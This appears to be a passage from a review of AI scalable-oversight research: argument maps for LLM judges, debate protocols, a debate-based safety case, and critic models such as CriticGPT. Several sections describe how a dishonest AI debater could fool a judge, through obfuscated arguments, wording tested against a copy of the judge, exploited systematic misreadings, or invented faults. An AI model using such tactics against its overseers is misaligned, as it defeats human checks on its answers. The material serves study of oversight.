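Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, made the most direct comparison so far between reading a map and calculating from it. They used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about six kinds of debate: online attempts to change someone's view, two collections of formal debates, public debates with an audience vote, US Supreme Court arguments, and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, wrote arguments from each speaker's point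 of view and rated them. In the deeper version, it also wrote arguments about those arguments. The same arguments then led to a verdict in three ways:

| How the system reached a verdict | One layer of arguments | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| A model read the arguments as text | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| A model read them as a graph with scores | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| DF-QuAD with weighted links | 78.3% | 78.4% |

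Reading the graph made almost no difference to accuracy. With two layers, the graph judge was right on about 25 more questions than the text judge, and with one layer it was right on about five fewer. The graph judge also had the advantage of an initial estimate of the answer, which the text judge lacked. This estimate came from Perplexity Decider, a model that gives probabilities for fixed options. Accepting it every time would have given the right answer on 77.0% of questions, more than the graph judge got right.

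The formula's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because the formula started from the same estimate. When Han and colleagues replaced the estimate with a neutral 0.5, the formula's accuracy fell to 74.8%, about the same as the judges'. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.4% just by reading the original debate. The formula got 31 more questions right than Perplexity Decider's estimate did, and the reported percentages imply that about 22 of these were Supreme Court cases. On those cases, a majority vote of five ordinary answers was more accurate than the formula, at 83.6% against 81.0%. When the estimate gave one answer a probability of 0.8 or more, the formula corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

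The map's separate ratings for soundness and relevance do seem to have helped. Han and colleagues had the model rate whether each argument was sound and whether it bore on its target, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.7% when they combined the two ratings. This fits the distinction between premises and inferences, since an argument can be true and still irrelevant.

Individual links could also decide a verdict. In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the question was whether the side in favour had won over more of the audience. The map included two arguments that emotional anecdotes from the opposing side would not convert undecided voters. With those two links, the claim that the side in favour had won had a strength of 0.526, and the system correctly accepted it. Without them, the strength was 0.492, so a reconstruction that missed both would have reversed the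 verdict.

These results provide little evidence about whether maps help judges reach the truth. The questions are about who won or what an institution decided, and a system could predict an audience's verdict well by predicting the audience's mistakes. The arguments were also not strict reconstructions, because the model could add its own reasons.

A second experiment by Han and colleagues did concern facts, using web passages that contradict each other. A program worked out which passages survived attacks from more credible ones. On one dataset, a model given only the passages was right 78.2% of the time. Adding labels that showed which passages had survived lowered its accuracy to 76.7%, while adding both the labels and credibility scores raised it to 80.3%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a judge should see both whether a claim counts as defeated and why.

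### People reading maps

The best evidence that maps help comes from human judges. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people puzzles along with a model's reasoning, shown either as an argument map or as organised text with the same content. A third of the reasoning supported a wrong answer. When this happened on hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, people who saw maps followed the wrong answer 20 percentage points less often and found the right answer 18 points more often. On easy verbal puzzles, the maps made no reliable difference.

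Maps made people correct the model's errors 23 points less often on visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. Debates about text are more like the verbal puzzles, but the result shows that a map can also hinder checking. People were less satisfied with maps on the verbal puzzles, where maps helped, and more satisfied with them on the visual puzzles, so their preferences were a poor guide to whether maps helped. Maps gave people who enjoy effortful thinking more protection from wrong reasoning, but also made them reject more correct reasoning.

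Adding structure does not always improve on plain text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, some with one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of correct solutions. When the solution gave a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet slightly more people preferred that format. None of the formats was an argument map, and each percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements.

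### A test that isolates reconstruction errors

In the puzzle experiment, the maps accurately presented reasoning that was itself wrong. An overseer also needs to know what happens when the reasoning is fine and the map misrepresents it. To find out, researchers could give the same judge the same debates in four versions:

| What the judge receives | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | The starting point |
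| Transcript and an expert's map | Against the transcript alone, what a good map adds |
| Transcript and a model's map | Against the expert's map, what the model's errors cost |
| Transcript and the expert's map with one planted error | Against the intact expert's map, what that error does |

The debated questions would need known answers. A model judge could see all four versions in separate sessions, but human judges would remember the debate, so each version would need different people to judge it.

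The planted errors should include those that matter most in a debate, such as a missing attack, an attack labelled as support, an undercut redrawn as a rebuttal, and a reply with no link to its objection. Planting the same kind of error on both decisive and minor points would show how much the location matters. Some maps should also contain harmless changes, in case judges react to any alteration. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) used this control. *EngTrace* (2025) adds another useful control by crediting a model judge with catching a planted defect only if it does not also object to the same step without the defect.

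The test would be worth repeating without the transcript, because access to the source can matter a great deal. In the clinical study, model judges were much better at noticing misreported values when they could see the original health records. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote rulings on Supreme Court cases in which one side's argument misstated a procedural fact. The models had access to the correct case record, and only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the error.

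Errors in a map's links may be harder to catch, since every sentence on the map can still match the transcript. In *EngTrace*, researchers planted 60 conceptual mistakes in engineering solutions without changing any numbers, and none of the four model judges labelled more than about a third of them as errors.

Because the judge sees the same debates each time, the analysis can focus on the verdicts that change. Suppose that 400 debates give these results for the transcript alone and the transcript with an expert's map:

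| | Right with the map | Wrong with the map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without the map** | 292 | 12 | 304 |
| **Wrong without the map** | 28 | 68 | 96 |
| **Total** | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Accuracy rises from 76% to 80% with the map. The verdicts differ in 40 debates, and the version with the map is correct in 28 of them. If the map made no difference, each version should be correct in about 20. McNemar's test measures how surprising a split of 28 to 12 would be in that case. Its statistic is (28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 6.4, which gives p ≈ 0.01. An exact calculation gives 0.017. If the researchers had used a different set of 400 debates for each version, the same accuracies would have given p ≈ 0.17, which is evidence too weak to support a conclusion.

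Some verdicts would change even if the judge saw the same version twice. The model reviewer that Bąba and Chudziak tested was inconsistent on 6.2% of intact maps, and a judge with the same rate would change about 25 of 400 verdicts. Researchers should therefore run each version several times and compare how often verdicts differ between versions with how often they differ between runs of the same version.

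No published study appears to have run this test. Bąba and Chudziak planted errors in maps and measured whether a reviewer noticed them, but didn't ask a judge for a verdict. Xie and colleagues measured how an error in a lawyer's argument affected a ruling, but used no map. Elasky and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when the same judge saw different parts of a debate, also without maps. Nowak and colleagues list as future work a study of whether maps help people notice planted errors.

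A lack of suitable debates may be part of the problem. The debates that Sanayei and colleagues used have expert maps but no known right answers, and the detective-story debates, where the culprit is known, don't come with maps. Somebody would probably have to map a few hundred debates by hand before the test could begin.

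## What misread arguments do to debate between two models

If lies are harder to defend than to expose, as Irving and colleagues hope, a judge does not need to follow everything relevant to a question. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it is small enough for the judge to check. Debate would then need far less argument reconstruction than a complete map does, although the few readings it needs would matter more.

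### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them but can tell whether any one number is prime. Alice also has to say how many of the primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

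For most questions, the full reason for an answer is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is good evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong. Similarly, a beginner can tell which of two Go professionals is probably better by counting the score of one game, without understanding the moves.

In their formal version, the judge is a fast program H that answers yes or no. In a two-turn debate about a question q, Alice wins if she has a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

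∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" condition. With enough turns, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. After a single unopposed argument, H can settle only problems in NP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that makes no mistakes, so Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy.

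### What the opponent and the judge have to understand

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the patch dispute. One model, the coder, writes a large change to a program, and another, the reviewer, reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library, a claim that a human judge can quickly check.

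The reviewer has to find the faulty step, and the judge has to understand that step and how it affects the conclusion, but nobody in this exchange needs a map of the whole program. If the versions differ, the documentation is no longer good evidence of how the library behaves, but the function may still return the right value. The reviewer's last point is therefore an undercut, though a judge could easily misread it as proof of a bug. Rejecting the code could still be reasonable if the coder has to show that it works and has no other evidence.

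When debaters count primes, a total is always the sum of its halves, so it is clear how a small claim affects a large one. In ordinary language, somebody has to work that out. Irving and colleagues raise a similar worry about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters might narrow their dispute to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. A judge who has never heard of functors could check the logical form, but might not notice a word that changes its meaning between statements. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and left the question of whether people can judge such steps to experiments.

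The debate rules proposed by Irving and colleagues also affect which reading errors matter. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments, which treats convergent reasons as if they were linked. If the debater opposing the patch shows that the reviewing engineer never approved it, that debater wins, although the 400 passed tests still support deploying. The rule makes sense in training, where it teaches debaters to give only reasons that hold up. But a judge deciding whether to deploy the patch should not assume that the winner is right about it. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater overstated it.

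### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Irving and colleagues' approach requires the honest debater to find the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions and found that the honest debater often could not do this. They explain in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both debaters know is flawed although neither can locate the flaw.

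Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without doing much of the work of factoring the number. They don't think this example would fool a judge, who could see that one side's task is much harder than the other's. Their physics examples were harder to tell from honest arguments.

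They describe a general recipe for building such arguments. The debater picks a claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim with further claims chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many plausible false claims from which the wrong answer follows. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

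Misreading makes obfuscated arguments even harder to catch. Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 steps and one flaw, an honest argument has 100 steps and no flaw, and the judge misjudges 5% of steps. If the judge checks one step at random, the honest argument will fail 5.0% of the time and the dishonest one 5.9%. Barnes and Christiano ran into a version of this problem with their honest arguments. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict, which they thought was probably too much to expect of the judge.

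Better reconstruction would not solve the problem, because the debaters may understand perfectly how the steps fit together and still not know which one is false. But an opponent who has misread an ordinary argument may also be sure that the conclusion is wrong and unable to say why. The judge cannot easily tell whether the flaw is impossible to find or the opponent has overlooked it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments whose flaws random checks would find. Such an argument must be either short or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols build on these two possibilities.

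### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, showed that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. For a large change to a program, this would mean documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

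Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, lets debaters explore a small part of the argument again. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains when she was right about the direction of Bob's errors, and she gains more for larger errors.

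Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the 2018 rules, Bob would have to name the false one. Now he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, and if it is, his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, but he does need to judge well how likely each part of the argument is to be flawed.

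This protection comes with a condition called *stability*. An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims seldom change its conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. The claim becomes false only if at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, turn out to be wrong. This gives ρ = 4. For an argument that needs every one of its n premises, ρ = n. If each premise has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion about the drug is wrong at most 20% of the time, while the limit for an argument that needs all eight of its premises is 40%.

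An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, so the protocol is less useful because it rejects some correct arguments that are unstable. Even when the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026, after three of them found that the original definition of stability had led to an error in the main theorem. Alice also has to use only a few subclaims in each round, because Bob's computation can grow exponentially with their number.

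In the patch dispute, many overlapping tests could make the argument stable for the parts of the program they cover. But the defender's case for the payment module depends entirely on the unstated premise that a patch cannot break a module it does not touch. A good estimator would give this premise a low probability, and the defender would have to find other support. But an estimator who had not noticed the premise could not assign it a probability.

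### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in them. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last claim.

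Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 published papers support a statistical method, and that a majority is enough to justify using it. If a majority doesn't support it, Alice must have wrongly counted at least 17 of her 66 papers, so a random pick from the 66 will find a wrongly counted paper more than a quarter of the time. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol rejects that argument as too fragile.

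A debate's chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single debate catches the lie with probability 1/64, so it would take about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Running those debates is still far better than checking all of the roughly 970,000 claims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each level. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that can be queried but not inspected.

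The calculation assumes that the human judge never errs. If the judge were wrong on 5% of final claims, an honest Alice would lose about 10 of the 190 debates, and a dishonest Alice who was as hard to catch as possible would lose about 12. Three judges who err independently and decide by majority vote would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. An honest Alice would then be expected to lose about one debate, and a dishonest Alice about four. Voting would not help if all three judges misread a claim in the same way.

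Li and colleagues emphasise that Bob only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to choose where to look, without working out which of her subclaims are false. This makes reconstruction more important, because the guarantee depends on how the subclaims combine. In the mathematics, everyone agrees in advance on the rule for combining them, and people can easily check that each breakdown follows it.

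A debate in ordinary language has no such agreed rule. The patch's defender could list ten modules, argue that nine will work after the change, and call the case robust because it survives a mistake about any one of them. But a patch that breaks one module is not safe, so the conclusion needs all ten. A judge or opponent who accepts the defender's structure will calculate a sensitivity that is too low. The stability bound covers mistakes about whether subclaims are true, but not mistakes about how they fit together.

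### Who misreads the argument, and who can correct it

In a debate, the other side has a reason to correct some reading errors. Who can do so depends on who made the mistake:

| Who misreads | Example from the patch dispute | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The defender | It reads "reviewed" in the engineer's log as "approved". | The opponent, if it has seen the log and has a turn left |
| The opponent | It attacks the claim that the patch has no faults at all, which nobody made. | The defender, by restating what it claimed |
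| The judge | It takes the objection about the payment module as a dispute over the number of passed tests. | Either debater, but only if the judge says what it understood |

An opponent can also miss a weak premise. The defender benefits and will not point it out, so only the judge can catch it. The judge's own errors are the hardest to correct, because the debaters usually don't learn of them before the verdict. A simple remedy would be for the judge to state, before the last turn, the point in dispute and what would follow if each side were right.

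Debate is more likely to catch random misreadings than systematic ones. If one debater misreads something at random, the other will probably read it correctly and object. But the debaters are often copies of the same model, and copies may share a systematic error. For example, if the model tends to mistake a point the speaker concedes for the speaker's main point, both copies may do so, in which case neither would object.

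The alignment team at UK AISI expects judges' random errors to cancel out over training, because a debater goes through many debates and occasional mistakes in its favour should balance mistakes against it. This requires the errors to favour both sides equally. When a judge misses an objection, even at random, the error always helps the side that the objection was against.

A judge's systematic errors change what debaters learn. If the judge regularly mistakes undercuts for unsupported denials, debaters will lose when they say "The tests do not cover the payment module". Training may then teach an honest debater to overstate its case by saying "This patch will break payments", which the judge understands but the debater cannot prove.

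A few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in a model that learns from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have to learn right answers from debate verdicts alone. It constructs problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels need not multiply mistakes in this way. The result shows that a low error rate among judges does not guarantee a low error rate in the trained model. It does not refute UK AISI's expectation about random errors, because it concerns worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts can fall anywhere.

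### What experiments with judges have found

Early experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges did better than model judges in every format. In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debates without hidden information and found that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. A judge may benefit from learning a fact in a hidden text even after misunderstanding the argument around it.

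Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments in 2026, with 507 participants in total. They wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each of ten topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one of the five experiments, in which individual judges answered the same question before and after reading a debate. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two groups started at different levels, and the gap of about nine points between their final scores is not conclusive for groups of this size, so the improvement within the debate group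 is better evidence for debate.

Combining people's verdicts seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues took votes within groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. One would expect this if many errors differ from person to person. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards.

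When model judges had no assigned starting beliefs, debate clearly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, but the change was not statistically reliable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. All three small open-weight models got worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance.

Panels of models gained little from being larger. In panels where every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers told some judges to hold a correct general belief and others a mistaken one. Among judges outvoted two to one after the debate, those with the correct belief gave up the right answer during discussion 25.8% of the time, while those with the mistaken belief switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas. Copies of one model are likely to share its systematic errors,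 so agreement among three copies is weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

The study does not show whether misreading caused any of these errors, because Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's choice of statement and confidence but not how the judge interpreted the arguments. Gemma-3-4B may have failed to follow the arguments, or it may have understood them and found the wrong side more convincing. Asking judges to restate the main objection before giving a verdict would help separate these explanations. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why well-informed models gained so little.

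How debaters present their arguments can also sway human judges, whichever side is right, as Liu and colleagues found.

### Would numbered arguments solve the problem?

Much of the difficulty of reading a debate could disappear if the debaters wrote their arguments in an explicit format. The patch's defender might have to write:

```
1. The patch passed all 400 tests.
2. Those tests would expose any serious fault in the patch.
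3. From 1 and 2 together: the patch has no serious fault.
```

An opponent who says that the tests skip the payment module would then have to name the disputed claim, in this case claim 2. The judge would not have to work out which claim the objection is about, and a program could check that every objection names one.

Barnes and Christiano tried rules of this kind because debaters in free-form debates could be evasive. Each side stated a set of claims and objected to the other side's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Dishonest debaters then made claims that were all true but together gave a misleading impression, which left the honest side with no false claim to attack. The defender could do this by leaving out claim 2 and drawing the conclusion from claim 1 alone.

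Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question to each round about which answer is better, given the claims made so far. An opponent can use it to argue that the claims do not support the conclusion. An explicit format needs something like this question, because a list of claims alone leaves no room for such an undercut.

*Cross-examination* is a way to deal with ambiguity in a debate. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate moved to next, so it cannot choose a meaning to suit that part. If the debater and its copy disagree, the opponent can show this to the judge.

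These rules do not remove the need to read carefully. A debater who writes its own map can still omit a doubtful premise, or present an argument that needs every premise as if it would hold without one of them. Explicit arguments also become long. Barnes and Christiano found that experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument a layperson could check step by step. Explicit formats do not prevent obfuscated arguments either, since Barnes and Christiano discovered the problem while using one.

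Still, the reply is strong. Models in 2025 were worst at finding links between claims, especially attacks, and an explicit format makes the debaters state these links themselves. The judge must still notice missing premises, check that words keep their meaning, and decide whether the stated structure is right. These tasks are difficult, but they are fewer, and an honest opponent can help with all of them.

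### From student essays to debate transcripts

Most scores for argument reconstruction come from student essays and other short texts, and they may understate how well models would do on debates. Models find attacks hard to identify, partly because attacks are rare in essays. Attacks are much more common in debates, where the speakers' names also show which side each claim belongs to. An essay score counts every link between claims, while a debate verdict may depend on only a few. A reader can also ask a debater what a sentence meant.

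Debates are also harder to reconstruct because they often concern technical subjects, and because a reply may answer something from several speeches earlier. The 2024 models that Sanayei and colleagues tested found links between arguments less accurately in longer exchanges, and newer models may have the same difficulty in debates with hundreds of claims.

Debaters, unlike students, can choose their words to exploit a particular reader's mistakes, and this is probably the most important difference between them. Suppose a judge misreads one wording in twenty in the writer's favour. For essays, this is an error rate of 5%. But a debater that tries twenty wordings on a copy of the judge has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, if the errors are independent. Training could have a similar effect without deliberate search, because it rewards whatever wording wins. Carro and colleagues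 acknowledge a related limit in their study, in which the debaters argued for assigned statements and were not trained against the judges. Their results therefore describe average performance, not what happens when a debater looks for the judge's weaknesses.

Essay scores can help researchers identify which kinds of link a model confuses, but they are a poor estimate of how often a judge would misread a trained debater. To estimate that, researchers would need expert maps of debates between models trained to win.

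### What a safety case would have to assume

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. UK AISI's alignment team outlined one for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The sketch concerns a model that helps an AI company with research inside a sealed data centre, where it would take many bad actions to cause serious harm. It rests on four main claims: training has taught the model to play the debate game well, playing it well leads to correct answers nearly all the time, the error rate stays low during use, and an error rate that low cannot lead to disaster.

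Correct reading matters most for the claim that good play leads to correct answers. Several of the assumptions behind that claim depend on it:

| Assumption | How misreading could break it |
|---|---|
| Human judges have limited systematic error. | They regularly misunderstand a type of argument, and debaters learn to use it. |
| The model that stands in for human judges during training matches them closely. | It reads some arguments differently from the people it imitates. |
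| Breaking an argument into parts does not make a false conclusion look true. | A word changes its meaning from one part to another. |
| Small errors do not change the conclusion. | The argument needs every premise, but the judge believes it can survive losing one. |
| Debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments. | An honest estimator misjudges which parts of the argument are doubtful. |

UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. It proposes trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but notes that the results may not carry over to other subjects. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. Other parts of the case do not depend on reading arguments. For instance, the developers would need evidence that the model had not avoided certain strategies during training to keep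 them from being reinforced.

The assumption about changing meanings is especially relevant to reconstruction. Suppose the patch's defender makes the subclaims that a patch that passes these tests is safe and that a safe patch needs no plan for undoing it. In the first subclaim, "safe" means no riskier than the software already running, but in the second it means free of serious faults. Someone judging either subclaim alone could reasonably accept it. Together they seem to show that this patch needs no such plan, but that conclusion does not follow.

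UK AISI points out that judges who see only the final subclaims might miss such a shift. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Judges can often do without a full map of the argument, but only someone who compares subclaims from different parts of it can see this error. An honest opponent could point out the inconsistency if the rules allowed it. Otherwise the protocol needs a separate check that important terms mean the same thing throughout.

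## What misread arguments do to oversight by critique

A critic has an easier job than a debater, because it attacks one answer and doesn't have to defend another. The judge also has less to follow, often a single objection instead of a long exchange. But if the critic misreads the answer, or the judge misreads the critic, there may be no later turn to correct the mistake.

### What a useful critique has to do

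A useful critique restates its target correctly, locates a fault, and shows that the fault matters. Suppose the patch changes a library that the payment module uses. A complete critique could be as short as this:

> The case for deploying the patch is that it passed all 400 tests. None of those tests runs the payment module. The patch changes a library that the payment module uses, so it could break payments and still pass every test.

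A critique can fail at any of these stages:

| Failure | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It misstates the target. | "The defender says the tests cover payments. They don't." | The defender truthfully replies that it never said so, and the judge drops the matter. |
| It invents a fault. | "Test 212 failed." | A judge who doesn't open the test log may block a safe patch. |
| It finds a fault that doesn't matter. | "Two of the tests have misleading names." | The judge wastes time or marks the patch down for nothing. |
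| It doesn't show why the fault matters. | "The tests do not cover the payment module." | The judge can't tell whether the patch could affect payments. |

The last example is the objection from the original dispute. It is true and important, but the defender could still answer that the patch does not touch that module. That answer would not work against the complete critique, which mentions the shared library.

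### Early model critics

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues showed that critiques written by models could help people find flaws in short summaries. Participants found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them. When someone had written the summary to be misleading, participants with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

The researchers also measured separately whether a model could detect that an answer was flawed and whether it could state the flaw. As models grew, their ability to state flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to detect them, so they may have detected flaws that they did not state. A judge who is told only that an answer is flawed can do little with that warning. Barnes and Christiano's human debaters had a similar problem with obfuscated arguments.

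The critic had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect. The researchers could use a separate score to decide when to ask for a critique, but a critic that always has to object will sometimes have to make up a flaw.

Invented faults became a central concern with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers created bugs with known locations by paying programmers to insert subtle ones into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each as if they had found it in a review. The programmers then rated critiques without knowing who had written them. On code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and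 spent about 50 minutes on each example.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. When human reviewers edited CriticGPT's drafts, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. Together, a reviewer and the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. But the reviewers could run the code, whereas someone reviewing a policy argument has no equivalent way to test a doubtful comment.

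### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested critics with five pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer, and a second copy of that model decided whether to agree with it. Both copies then gave speeches, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, published fuller scores and added mathematics problems. The results for code and logic were:

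| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, with critic | Verdicts that approved a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
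| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no reliable difference in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7 points, because that prompt improved the judge's score without a critic. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. This is especially valuable in training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

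One reader objected that macro-F1 can favour debate just because a judge who hears both sides gives more balanced verdicts. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points in the three successful pairings and by about one point or less in the others. More balanced verdicts therefore don't explain the result.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critique instead of treating it as testimony. The error rates that Elasky and colleagues report imply the accuracies in this table. "Judge alone" means that the judge saw only the answer, and the last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

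| Stronger model | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 91% | 92% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 78% | 81% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78% | 89% | 88% | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83% | 80% | 83% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 75% | 76% | 78% | 67% → 53% |

In every pairing, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic or slightly better.

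Two of the transcripts show the difference checking makes. In one programming problem, the answer assumed that a certain total for a tree with n nodes could be as low as n. The critic argued that the minimum was 2n − 1. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, tried a tree with three nodes, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the answer. In another problem, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

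The figures for checking need some caution because Claude Opus labelled the transcripts for whether the judge had checked, and no person has reviewed its labels. A judge can also check carefully and still follow the critic too closely. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, and models from one family may share blind spots. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judges' behaviour is "just rubber stamping".

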